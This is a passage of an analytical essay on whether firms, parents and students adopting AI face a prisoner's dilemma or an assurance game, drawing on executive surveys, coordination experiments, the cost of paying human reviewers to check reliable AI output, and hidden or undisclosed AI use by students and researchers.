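In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in early 2025, 64 percent acknowledged that the risk of falling behind "drives investment in some technologies" before they clearly understand the value, according to APMdigest's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles*. That statement is about technology in general, not AI specifically, and only 37 percent thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology.

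BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) asked 640 chief executives to pick the statement that best reflected how they felt about investing in AI. Two of the options were "Confident that AI will pay off" and "Pressured to act or risk falling behind".

| Region | Confident | Pressured |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% |
| United States | 52% | 23% |
| Continental Europe (four countries) | 61% | 19% |
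| Middle East and Africa | 63% | 15% |
| Japan | 70% | 20% |
| Greater China | 73% | 8% |
| India | 76% | 3% |

In Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026*, a survey of 2,500 chief executives, 65 percent feared their business was missing opportunities because it invested too little. Seventy-two percent expected humans to remain accountable in 2030, but a person can be accountable for work they cannot check.

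IBM, BCG and Cisco all sell AI products, advice or equipment, so they benefit when executives worry about being late. Even if every answer is sincere, the surveys can't show which game firms are playing, because holding out while rivals delegate hurts a firm in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. The confident answer is also ambiguous, since it could come from someone who would delegate whatever rivals did, or from someone who thinks AI is good for the whole industry, in which case there is no collective problem.

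The surveys suggest that most executives do not give rivals as their main reason. In every region, more of them chose confidence than pressure from rivals. If the confident ones would go ahead whatever their rivals did, promises from competitors could influence only a minority.

Executives may also have different interests from their firms. Half of the chief executives in the BCG survey thought their job stability depended on getting AI right. A chief executive who expects to be fired for moving too slowly might delegate to AI even when the firm would earn more by keeping people. A competitor's promise to keep people would then help only if the board took it into account.

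### What a human is worth to clients

In the earlier example of local service firms, a firm whose competitors all keep their teams gains by automating if its own team adds less than 19 cents of margin to each dollar of sales. *The Reverse Big Push* cites field experiments as evidence that human involvement has commercial value, but the two most relevant ones don't measure this margin.

The closer of the two is *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, a study of investment advice by Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025). In late 2021 they recruited customers at two branches of a large German savings bank and gave each €100 to invest, or not, in each of ten personal loans. Customers decided once on their own and again after receiving advice. Some learned that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with the AI. For the four loans on which both sources gave identical advice,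 customers followed the banker and AI 79 percent of the time and the AI alone 68 percent of the time.

Both sources were correct on seven of the ten loans, so the banker did not make the advice better on average. A third group received the banker's advice with no mention of AI, and followed it about as often as the group that knew about the AI. From these results and a further online experiment, Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker's involvement worked mainly by increasing emotional trust, especially for riskier loans.

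Three things weaken this support for keeping experts. If clients respond to a human presence more than to human skill, a firm could replace its experts with cheaper staff who present the AI's advice. It would save most of the salaries and might lose few clients, which would make it more attractive to delegate while competitors keep people. The customers also paid nothing for the advice, so the 11-percentage-point difference cannot be converted into cents of margin. And people who visit a bank branch may value human contact more than most people do.

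Attitudes may have changed since 2021, too. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant. They preferred the AI's advice, although neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. The human advisers were ordinary participants, so the result is weak evidence about bankers or auditors, but it casts doubt on the idea that people generally find a human more appealing.

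The second experiment measured workers' productivity rather than customers' preferences. In *Automation Enables Specialization*, Gong and Png (2022) rotated cashiers in four Singapore supermarkets between ordinary checkouts and ones where a machine took the payment. Cashiers scanned goods over 10 percent faster when they didn't have to handle payments. Automating part of a job can therefore make the person who does the rest more productive, which lowers the cost of employing people whatever competitors do. But Gong and Png note that the machine took over the more skilled task. An audit firm that divided work this way would still have staff but might have no one able to check the AI.

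None of these experiments varied how many other providers still used people, so they can't show whether clients' demand for human work depends on how common it is. It also matters whether clients know that a firm uses AI. Yang and colleagues report that, in recent studies by others, people generally valued a product less when they knew that generative AI had helped make it. A firm that can delegate secretly avoids that loss of value and saves the salaries.

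### Paying people to check work that is nearly always right

Keeping people to review AI's work also becomes more expensive as AI improves. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. When AI rarely makes mistakes, a reviewer who approves everything will almost always look competent, so the firm has to pay reviewers a great deal to make careful checking worth their effort.

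Suppose checking a document catches every error and takes effort the reviewer values at $2. The firm can't observe the effort, so it pays a bonus for each document that turns out to be correct. If the AI gets one document in ten wrong, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by ten percentage points, and a $20 bonus is enough. If the AI gets one in a hundred wrong, the bonus has to be $200, and at one in a thousand it has to be $2,000. The reviewer collects nearly all of this money for documents that were already correct before the check.

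At an error rate of one in a hundred, $2 of checking is worthwhile if an error costs the firm more than $200. But if the firm has to pay $200 per document to get the checking done, an error must cost more than $20,000 to justify it. If an error costs between $200 and $20,000, oversight would be worth the effort but the firm won't pay for it. Knowledge at Wharton lists three ways a firm might respond. The firm could limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

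*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. Let p be the AI's error rate. If reviewers are indifferent to risk and their pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, that pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Checking only a random sample of the work doesn't avoid this. More complicated schemes may be cheaper, but under any scheme based only on accuracy, pay must still grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, the first minimum rises a hundredfold and the second threefold.

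Both results assume that the firm can't penalize a reviewer for mistakes. An auditor who could lose a license for missing a fraud has a reason to be careful even without a bonus.

Yin and colleagues also propose planting errors as a solution. If the firm corrupts one document in twenty and pays $40 for each planted error that the reviewer corrects, checking earns the reviewer an average of $2 per document, however reliable the AI is. The firm's cost stays at about $2 per document instead of rising without limit. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones, which could become difficult when the AI's remaining mistakes are rare and subtle. A firm that has let its experts go may also have nobody who can design convincing errors.

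The cost of oversight doesn't depend on rivals' choices, so it raises the net gain from delegating by the same amount at every level of x. In the assurance version of the audit example, g(x) was 3x − 1. If motivating reviewers costs each firm that keeps people an extra k, g(x) becomes 3x − 1 + k. When k is 0.5, a firm keeps people only if at least five-sixths of the others do, up from two-thirds. When k is between 1 and 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When k is above 2, firms earn more if all delegate than if all keep people, though investors who rely on the audits may be worse off.

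Assurance therefore can't solve this problem, because a competitor's promise to keep its reviewers doesn't make another firm's reviewers more attentive. Competitors could help more practically, perhaps by sharing a stock of planted errors, but that would take more cooperation than a promise to keep reviewers.

### How firms respond to their competitors' use of AI

When firms in an industry adopt AI at the same time, they may be responding to each other or to a fall in its price. Comparing firms at different levels of adoption doesn't settle which, because it doesn't show how a firm reacts to a rival. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that, outside the technology sector, companies with intermediate levels of AI adoption had roughly 2 to 6 percent fewer employees than those with minimal adoption, while companies with deep integration had around 20 percent more. Large firms can spread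 the fixed cost of AI over more revenue, so size may lead to adoption instead of the reverse.

Two experiments avoided the problem by giving randomly chosen firms information about their competitors. *Innovation without borders* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of them, which was part of a European Central Bank survey in late 2025 and covered 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries. Each firm guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. Half the firms then learned the actual figures.

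Firms had underestimated domestic competitors' AI investment by 14 percentage points on average. Those that received the figures planned to put 10.1 percent of their investment over the next twelve months into AI, compared with 8.3 percent for the rest. Baumann and colleagues estimate that when a firm expects one more percentage point of its domestic competitors to invest in AI, it raises this planned share by 0.57 percentage points. Expectations about foreign competitors had no significant effect.

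If this relationship continued in a straight line, the average firm would plan to spend nothing on AI once it expected fewer than about 9 percent of its domestic peers to invest. That would rule out investing as a dominant strategy and suggest an assurance game. But the information only raised the average expectation from about 24 to 28 percent, so 9 percent is far below the range the experiment tested. And the first firms to invest in AI did so when hardly any of their peers had.

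The slope is more reliable than the extrapolation, but it doesn't distinguish between the two games, because g(x) rises with x in both audit examples. If spending on AI is a fair guide to automation, a positive slope is evidence against the layoff model's assumption that rivals' choices make no difference. The experiment also doesn't show that firms regret the result. Baumann and colleagues are concerned that European firms invest too little in AI.

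Why a firm responds to its competitors matters as much as how strongly it responds. It might follow them to avoid losing business to them, or because their choices suggest that AI works. If it is only learning from them, a pledge by competitors to keep people for the good of the profession shouldn't change its plans, because the pledge contains no new information about AI. Assurance can therefore work only to the extent that the firm is responding to competition.

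Baumann and colleagues found larger effects in less concentrated domestic markets, which is consistent with firms responding to competition. In an earlier experiment, *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) gave similar information to half of about 3,000 Italian firms in a Bank of Italy survey. The effects were somewhat larger in more concentrated markets, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must play some role.

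The Italian results also differ by technology. Firms became 0.70 percentage points more likely to plan to adopt robots for each additional percentage point of competitors they expected to adopt advanced technology. Plans to adopt AI did not change significantly, although the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Cullen and colleagues suggest that many firms already used AI, or were still trying it out and so reacted cautiously to news about competitors.

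Both experiments measured plans to adopt technology, which may reveal little about staffing. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment at their own firm over the previous three years. Most of these firms had adopted AI without yet having to choose between keeping people and delegating their work, or at least without laying people off to delegate it.

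Most firms underestimate how many of their competitors use AI, so accurate figures on adoption tend to increase their spending on it. Anyone hoping to reassure firms would need to give them a different fact, such as the share of competitors that still train people to work without AI. Neither experiment measured what firms believed about that share.

### Measuring the choice itself

A decisive study would change what competitors do. Researchers could choose a profession with many separate local markets, such as accounting, and pay some firms to keep and train human reviewers for several years. The share of firms paid would vary at random across markets, from none to all but one, so that shocks affecting competing firms alike would not bias the results. The remaining firms would know that their competitors were keeping people because of the payments, so they would learn nothing from it about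 how well AI works.

Each remaining firm would then state the smallest payment it would accept to keep its own reviewers. In a market where every competitor is under contract to keep theirs, that payment is what the firm would gain, on net, by delegating alone. As with the parents, firms that want a rule binding everyone are in a prisoner's dilemma if they ask for money even when all their competitors keep reviewers, and in an assurance game if they ask only when few competitors do. To check that firms had really kept their reviewers, researchers would plant errors in client accounts and see whether the staff could find them without AI. They would also tell clients in some markets which firms had kept reviewers and record what happened to fees, because a firm that delegates alone may gain only while nobody notices.

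Such a study would be slow and expensive. As a first step, the European Central Bank or the Bank of Italy could tell a random half of the firms in its survey how many competitors still train junior staff, then check payroll records a year or two later. If those firms trained more juniors than the other half, reassurance would have some promise. If they trained fewer, they would be acting like players in a game of chicken.

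## Whether large groups settle on the better outcome without enforcement

Even if audit firms or parents are in an assurance game, the members of a large group still have to come to expect the better outcome. They can fail to do so even when all of them want it.

### Why the threshold matters more than goodwill

In the second audit example, keeping human checkers is the better choice for a firm only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will keep them too. Suppose the firm instead has 50 rivals, and keeping is worthwhile only if all 50 keep, perhaps because one scandal at a firm without human checkers would destroy investors' trust in every audit. If each rival independently keeps with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them keep is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. That is less than two-thirds, so the firm delegates even though it is almost certain of each rival. It would keep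 only if it thought each rival was at least 99.2 percent likely to do so.

If 30 of the 50 rivals are enough, the firm needs to think each rival is only about 62 percent likely to keep. The table gives the chance of success for different thresholds.

| Chance that each rival keeps | All 50 of 50 keep | At least 30 of 50 keep | At least 300 of 500 keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
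| 75% | Nearly 0 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 55% | Nearly 0 | 29% | 1% |

Even a campaign that raised each rival's reliability from 75 to 99 percent would not be enough where everyone has to keep, and it would hardly be needed where 60 percent is enough. Reducing the number of firms that have to keep can therefore achieve more than making each firm more willing. A larger group always does worse where everyone has to keep, but where 60 percent is enough, the effect of size depends on how likely each member is to keep. If that likelihood is above 60 percent, a larger group is more certain to succeed, and if it is below, a larger group is more certain to fail.

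The calculation assumes that firms decide independently, but firms read the same news and buy from the same few AI suppliers. If there is a one in five chance that a new model comes out and lowers each rival's chance of keeping from 75 to 50 percent, the overall chance that at least 30 of the 50 keep drops from 99 to 82 percent.

AI delegation probably includes both kinds of threshold. A local service firm in the earlier example gains by keeping its team if about 47 percent of the others keep theirs. The threshold is similarly moderate for a pool of experts who can change employers, but much higher for a chain of work in which one unchecked step spoils the result. A profession may be able to influence which kind it faces. For example, if clients could tell which firms had human checkers, a scandal at a firm without them would do less damage to the rest.

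### What groups do in the laboratory

The best-known experiment on such groups used the harsher kind of threshold. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had each player choose an effort level. A player's pay rose with the lowest effort in the group and fell with the player's own effort, so nobody gained by choosing more than the lowest effort among the others. Any effort level was an equilibrium if everyone chose it, and everyone earned the most when all chose the highest.

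Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds. In the last round, at least one player in every group chose the lowest possible effort, as did 72 percent of players overall. The rest chose higher effort, which only cost them money. Brandts and Cooper (2004) note in *A Change Would Do You Good* that pairs playing a game of this kind, by contrast, almost always reach the highest effort within ten rounds. A player who thinks each of the others is 95 percent likely to choose the highest effort can be 95 percent confident that everyone will do so in a pair, but only 46 percent confident in a group of 16.

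People behave differently when the better outcome needs only a majority. A poll that spread on Twitter in 2023 asked people to choose a red or a blue pill. If more than half chose blue, everyone would live. Otherwise, only those who chose red would live. Red was safe whatever others did, yet 65 percent of more than 68,000 respondents chose blue.

In *Unrewarded Cooperation*, Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov (2025) turned the poll into a game for money, which groups of seven played ten times. The safe choice always paid £1. The cooperative choice paid £1 if at least four people made it and nothing otherwise, so it could never earn more than the safe one. Players cooperated 70 percent of the time, and groups reached the threshold in about 90 percent of rounds. Konovalov and colleagues attribute this to concern for others, since an extra cooperator can rescue those who took the risk.

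This is encouraging for delegation where a majority of keepers is enough, but players saved nothing by choosing the safe option, whereas a firm that delegates saves salaries. Cooperation also varied with the payoffs in ways that are hard to explain. Groups reached the threshold in only 58 percent of rounds when failed cooperation paid 50p instead of nothing, even though this made cooperating less risky. They reached it in 55 percent when the reward for success and for the safe choice doubled to £2, though only two groups played that version.

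It may also matter whether players know what the others have been told. One experiment found that a shared group identity helped people coordinate on high effort, but a later replication did not. Chen, Chen and Riyanto (2017), in *Common Knowledge in Coordination Games*, point out that the replicator did not read the instructions aloud, so players could not be sure that everyone had received the same ones. They conjecture that this explains the failure and designed new experiments to test the idea. If they are right, a public announcement that firms intend to keep their checkers would help firms coordinate more than the same assurance given to each firm in private.

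### Promises from people who gain by being believed

The obvious way to reassure others is to make a promise. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) let pairs of players send each other non-binding messages before a stag hunt. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2009) reports that no pairs reached the better equilibrium without messages, 53 percent did when one player could send a message, and 91 percent did when both could. *Coordination with Communication under Oath* gives 65 percent for one-way messages in the same experiment.

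The game theorist Robert Aumann had objected in 1990 that such promises may contain no information. In the second audit example, a firm that has already decided to delegate earns 3 if its rival keeps and 2 if its rival delegates. It wants the rival to keep, so it will promise to keep even though it plans to delegate. A firm that does plan to keep makes the same promise, so the rival can't tell the two apart.

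Aumann's objection applies only if T is greater than P, meaning that a delegator does better when others keep than when they delegate too. This is true in most of the AI cases. An automated service firm, for example, earns more if other firms keep their teams, and a parent who plans to allow AI may prefer that the child's classmates go without it. It is not true in Skyrms's simplest stag hunt, where a hare is always worth 3.

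In the game that Cooper and colleagues used, the safe choice paid the same regardless of what the partner did, so a player who meant to choose it had no reason to lie. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared a similar game with one in which such a player gains by lying. By Ellingsen and Östling's account, two-way messages raised coordination on the better equilibrium from 2 to 70 percent when players had no motive to lie. When they had one, only 19 percent of pairs that exchanged messages reached the better equilibrium. Clark and colleagues conclude that Aumann was right.

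Promises worked better in other experiments. Ellingsen and Östling also report a direct test of Aumann's objection in which 86 percent of pairs reached the better equilibrium after one-way messages. In another stag hunt experiment, by Burton, Loomes and Sefton, coordination was 52 percent with one-way messages and 34 percent with two-way messages. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted that Aumann's argument had force but still suspected that talk would "do a good deal" to get the players to hunt stag.

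Ellingsen and Östling offer a reason why a promise might work even though it proves nothing about the speaker. They assume that people slightly prefer to tell the truth and think only a few steps ahead. Someone who thinks one step ahead expects the other player to choose at random and announce the choice honestly, and so acts on whatever the other player promises. Someone who thinks two steps ahead expects to be believed, and so promises to keep rather than delegate. That person then does keep, because keeping is the best response to a partner who keeps.

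The same reasoning applies to larger groups in which the lowest effort determines everyone's pay, provided that every member sends a message and hears all the others. It can break down if even one person stays silent, because the rest don't know what that person will do. Ellingsen and Östling quote a review by Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber, who found that communication can solve even these games for fairly large groups, but called the amount required "extreme". All the members of a small profession could make public statements, which would be impossible for all the parents in a country. Silence would matter less if a majority were enough for the better outcome.

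What others have already done may be more convincing than what they say they will do. Duffy and Feltovich (2002), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared messages with information about a partner's previous choice in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game of chicken. Messages worked better than observation when the payoffs gave players reason to believe them, and worse when the payoffs did not. Because most delegators gain from being believed, a record of how many checkers a firm trained last year should reassure its rivals more than a statement of how many it will train next year.

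### Rules that stand out

People can sometimes coordinate without saying anything. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These answers were focal points, and Schelling thought that yes-or-no rules made better focal points than matters of degree. In war, "no gas" is a limit that both sides can recognize without discussion, while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom.

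Most firms can no longer realistically ban AI, but narrower rules can be just as simple. A rule that a named person must sign off requires no measurement, and auditors and doctors already sign their work. A ban on AI below a certain age would be easiest to agree on if that age already marked a change, such as the start of high school. By contrast, no one would independently think of requiring one trained reviewer for every 40 clients.

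However, a simple rule can be easy to obey without protecting anything. If the rule is that a named person must sign the work, that person can sign work they could neither have done nor checked. To protect competence, the rule would have to require signers to be able to redo the work without AI, which is harder to verify and a less obvious limit for a group to settle on.

A rule also has to stand out to parties who would gain different amounts from it. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that even small differences between players' payoffs can stop them from coordinating on an obvious label. In one of their games, two players chose X or Y and earned money only if they matched. When a match paid each of them $5, 76 percent chose X, enough for two random players to match 64 percent of the time. In another version, one player got $5 and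 the other $6 for matching on X, and the amounts were reversed for Y. The expected rate of matching fell to 46 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from tossing coins.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, tested whether people try harder for more money. Each of 288 British students played once, choosing between A and B, at one of three levels of payment.

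| Approximate payment for a match | Expected matches, equal payments | Expected matches, one player gets 20% more |
|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 75% | 50% |
| £5 | 72% | 50% |
| £15 | 96% | 50% |

Higher stakes strengthened the focal point when the players' interests were identical, but had no effect when those interests differed. Making the label more prominent has had mixed results. *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* (Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng) found that it helped when the degree of conflict was the same at every outcome, but not when some outcomes were more unequal or less efficient than others.

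Rules about AI are likely to burden some people more than others, like the staffing rules that large and small audit firms might disagree about. An age limit of 16 would be easy to accept for parents of a ten-year-old, but much harder for parents whose 15-year-old is about to take competitive exams. So a slogan that everyone recognizes may not be enough to settle which rule to follow.

Communication can help when people disagree about the rule, but someone has to go first, whereas in the 1992 stag hunt it was better for both players to speak. In an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues, which Ellingsen and Östling also describe, two players wanted to match but preferred different outcomes. They matched 48 percent of the time without messages, 55 percent when both sent messages at once, and 95 percent when only one could. A professional body could use both approaches by announcing one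 rule and then asking every member to state publicly whether they will follow it.

Delegating may already be the focal outcome. In the forum essay that prompted Demski's argument about bargaining, Raymond Arnold argues that, in general, people should expect each other to make the safe choice unless the group has discussed the alternative, agreed that it is worth the risk and made sure that everyone knows this. He adds that a person who makes the safe choice without such an agreement has not betrayed anyone. His example is a meeting that he had wanted to follow agreed rules of conversation. When the others talked as they liked, he took out his laptop and stopped paying attention.

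One reader replied that societies have plenty of stag hunts in which cooperation is the default, such as not murdering people, and Arnold acknowledged the point in a later review of his essay. The pill poll is another exception. Which choice people expect others to make seems to depend heavily on custom, so human checking has a better chance in professions where clients still expect it than in schoolwork, where most American teenagers already use AI.

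Another reader suggested that the hunters who most want the stag could insure the others against a failed hunt. In the second audit example, a firm that keeps while its rival delegates gets nothing. If an insurance fund paid it 1.5 in that case, the firm would need to be only one-third sure that its rival would keep, instead of two-thirds. The fund would pay nothing if both firms kept, but it would need a way to verify that the insured firm had kept.

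### Recovering from the worse outcome

Where delegation is already widespread, a group has to recover from the worse outcome, not just avoid it. Brandts and Cooper tested this with "firms" of four students acting as employees. In each round, each employee chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours on a shared task. Each hour cost the employee 5 pesetas, and everyone received a bonus for each hour worked by the employee who worked least. At the starting bonus of 6 pesetas, an employee in a firm where no one was working had to think each colleague at least 94 percent likely to start for joining in to be worthwhile. After ten rounds, at least one employee was working zero hours in 45 of 58 firms.

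Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus in most firms to 8, 10 or 14 pesetas. Of the 38 firms stuck at zero that received an increase, 27 had risen above zero ten rounds later, and in 15 of those every employee was working the full 40 hours. The largest increase worked no better than the smaller ones. Even at 8 pesetas, an employee needed to think each colleague about 85 percent likely to follow, so the change in payoffs alone hardly explains the recovery. Brandts and Cooper think the increase worked mainly as a cue for everyone to raise their hours at the same time. Pausing and restarting at the old bonus did not have this effect.

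In ten firms, the experimenters later cut the bonus from 14 back to 6. Eight of these firms had risen above zero effort, and four of the eight kept or regained their earlier level without the extra money. A longer history of failure made recovery somewhat harder. Employees who had spent 20 rounds at the low bonus responded to an increase at first, but gave up sooner when colleagues didn't follow.

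The bonus changed payoffs, so reassurance alone did not produce the recovery. But the result supports the transfer proposed for the service firms, which could end once enough of them had rebuilt their teams. It also suggests that the publicity and timing of a transfer may matter more than its size. In a follow-up, *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper (2005) let managers talk to employees as well as raise bonuses, and found that talking was more effective.

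Employees in the main experiment could see how much effort each colleague had made. In related work, Brandts and Cooper found that firms were much less likely to recover if employees saw only the lowest effort. An audit firm may be closer to the position of those employees, since it mostly hears about its rivals' checking when an audit has gone badly wrong.

### How far small games carry over

Participants in these experiments earned little. Those in Brandts and Cooper's took home about $26 in Cleveland and €21 in Barcelona, and those in the game based on the pill poll averaged about £12. Parravano and Poulsen's results suggest that larger sums would help people notice a shared solution but would not resolve a conflict over which one to choose. But their largest payment was £18, so the results are weak evidence about decisions that involve a whole payroll.

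Losses may matter more than the size of the gains. A firm that keeps its staff while others delegate can go bankrupt, whereas participants in the experiments could at worst earn less than they had hoped. Parravano and Poulsen cite studies in which people played stag hunts and similar games differently when they could lose money. Konovalov and colleagues cite evidence that the prospect of losses makes people cooperate more, so it could lead more firms to keep their staff. A firm that expects to lose money if everyone delegates might take a greater risk to prevent that outcome.

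In some respects, coordination was harder in the laboratory than it is in practice. The large groups that failed in 1990 played without talking, while firms have trade associations, long relationships and contracts with clients. Participants also could not limit the damage from the least committed member, whereas a profession might do so by certifying some firms and excluding others.

Recovery, however, was much easier in the laboratory, because an employee who had done nothing for ten rounds could work 40 hours in the next one at the same hourly cost as anyone else. Rebuilding a dismissed audit team is much slower and more expensive, so the results are better evidence about whether firms that still have their checkers can reassure one another than about whether an industry that has lost them could rebuild.

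## Pledges, disclosure and law when AI use is hard to see

Punishment and reassurance both depend on what people can observe, but for different reasons. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to detect and punish firms that dismiss their human checkers. In an assurance game, a firm that trusts its rivals to keep their checkers has no wish to secretly dismiss its own, so it needs to observe them only to establish that trust.

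Assurance therefore seems well suited to AI, which people can easily use in secret, except in games that are assurance games only because others can see who delegates. The second audit example is one of these. A lone delegator's payoff, T, fell from 5 to 3 because clients left a firm whose work nobody checked. Clients who can't tell that a firm delegates have no reason to leave. If they find out with probability q, the delegator expects 5 − 2q, which is less than the 4 it would get by not delegating only if q is above one-half. If q is below one-half, the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

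### Students who hide their AI use

For *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues interviewed 19 computing students at four American universities in 2025. Most hid their AI use from classmates and instructors by closing tabs, switching windows when a professor walked by or dimming their screens. Some felt like cheats even in courses that allowed AI. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly. One student who used ChatGPT herself admitted to judging classmates she saw using it.

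Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) had heard similar accounts the year before, in 17 interviews for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*. Seven students brought up shame or stigma without prompting. One described a seminar where AI was allowed but about half the students were afraid to use it in front of others, though they would use it at home.

Secrecy is consistent with an assurance game as well as a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a student who believes that most others use AI will use it too, and may hide it out of embarrassment. The interviews don't show that these students thought their classmates were working unaided. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that shame affects how visibly students use AI more than whether they use it. Several students had resolved to stop using AI but went back to it at the next deadline. Disapproval can lead students to hide their AI use on homework without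 giving it up, which leaves everyone less sure of what the others are doing.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for hidden AI use in students' behavior instead of asking them about it. They analyzed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, covering 2015 to 2025. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but ALEKS's graph problems require them to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9 percent among college students and 31.3 percent among high school students. The fall was only 9 percent among middle school students, and fifth graders showed no detectable change.

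On college placement tests that students took without a proctor, response times for word problems fell by 11.6 percent relative to graph problems, while on proctored tests they did not change. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* notes that the researchers could not see what else was on students' screens. But if students had simply become faster at word problems, their response times would have fallen on proctored tests too.

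Students also seem to have learned less. On proctored tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, while on unproctored tests they rose by 85 percent. A 25 percent fall in the odds would lower a student's chance of answering correctly from 80 to 75 percent. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. FutureEd describes a much larger drop, from about 80 to 60 percent correct.

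These results are good evidence of hidden delegation, but they don't show whether students are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. A student who cheats on a placement test gets into a higher course and mostly harms himself, whatever other students do, so the problem may be self-control. The results also show that proctors can prevent cheating on a test but can't make up for the practice students skipped at home.

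### What students believe about one another

Reassurance can help most when people overestimate how much others delegate. For *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) surveyed students at Middlebury College, a liberal arts college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025. On average, students estimated that 64.5 percent of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, while 62.0 percent of the same 474 students said they used AI at least occasionally. The questions were not identical, but on these figures there is hardly any misperception to correct.

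When students find a use of AI shameful, they can report far less of it than they attribute to their peers. Contractor and Reyes cite a survey at Dartmouth College by Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, in which 17.0 percent of students said they frequently used AI to draft essays, while students estimated that 63.4 percent of their peers did. The figures for explaining difficult concepts were much closer, at 66.4 and 72.3 percent.

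Either Dartmouth students greatly overestimate how many others delegate their essays, or they underreport doing it themselves. If the self-reported figure of 17 percent is right, publishing it could persuade students in an assurance game to write their own essays. If the true figure is closer to the 63 percent they estimate for others, the published one would be false, and students who knew what their friends did would have no reason to trust it. Reiter and colleagues surveyed university students using a method designed to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, and estimated that 16 percent had used AI in an exam or assignment without saying so. That favors the lower figure, but the question and the students were different.

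39.9 percent of Dartmouth students felt they had to use AI on assignments outside class because so many of their peers did. If they feel this pressure because they overestimate how many classmates delegate their essays, accurate information could relieve some of it. But accurate information increases the pressure on firms, which mostly underestimate their competitors' AI use.

### What researchers disclose

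Academic publishers have tried to make AI use visible by requiring authors to report it. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University analysed 5.2 million papers in 5,000 journals, according to Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026). About 70 percent of the journals had clear rules on AI. Yet He and Bu checked more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 for a disclosure and found one in only 76, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI*. There was about one disclosure for every 40 papers whose text showed statistical signs of AI.

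Much of this hidden use was probably language editing, which an author can hand to AI without losing the ability to do or check the research. When rules exempt such editing, a missing disclosure is hard to interpret. One critic, Glynn, told The Scientist that he considered it a lie not to disclose AI use, and that publishers should stop exempting "light editing" because it has no clear boundary. A rule without that exemption would also be a better focal point.

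Mathematicians disclose AI use far more often. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 papers submitted to two sections of a preprint server during one week in September 2026.

| Statement about AI in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for other purposes, such as language or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
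| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |

Only six papers stated that their authors had not used AI. A mathematician could therefore conclude only that between 4 and 60 percent of colleagues still worked without it. De Bie wrote to every paper's authors and asked those without a statement to add one, even if they had not used AI. He received 33 replies, and several authors promised to add a statement. The publisher Springer has told at least one journal's editors that it will require AI statements in new submissions by the end of 2026. Authors could still lie about their AI use, but they could no longer hide it by leaving out the statement.

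Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* describes mathematicians who use AI every day and recommend it to others, but hesitate to mention it in a paper because readers might judge them. Disclosure may be an assurance game, because a statement would probably attract less judgment if everyone included one. Universal disclosure would make AI use visible, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to use less AI.

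The largest pledge in the field is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group published in June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It calls on mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, take responsibility for the correctness of their results and reserve credit for people. One copy of its website lists 2,616 signatories, and a later copy, the Leiden Declaration's *Signatories*, lists 4,443. The title of Sloman's (2026) *Scientific American* article, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, suggests more restraint than the signers have promised.

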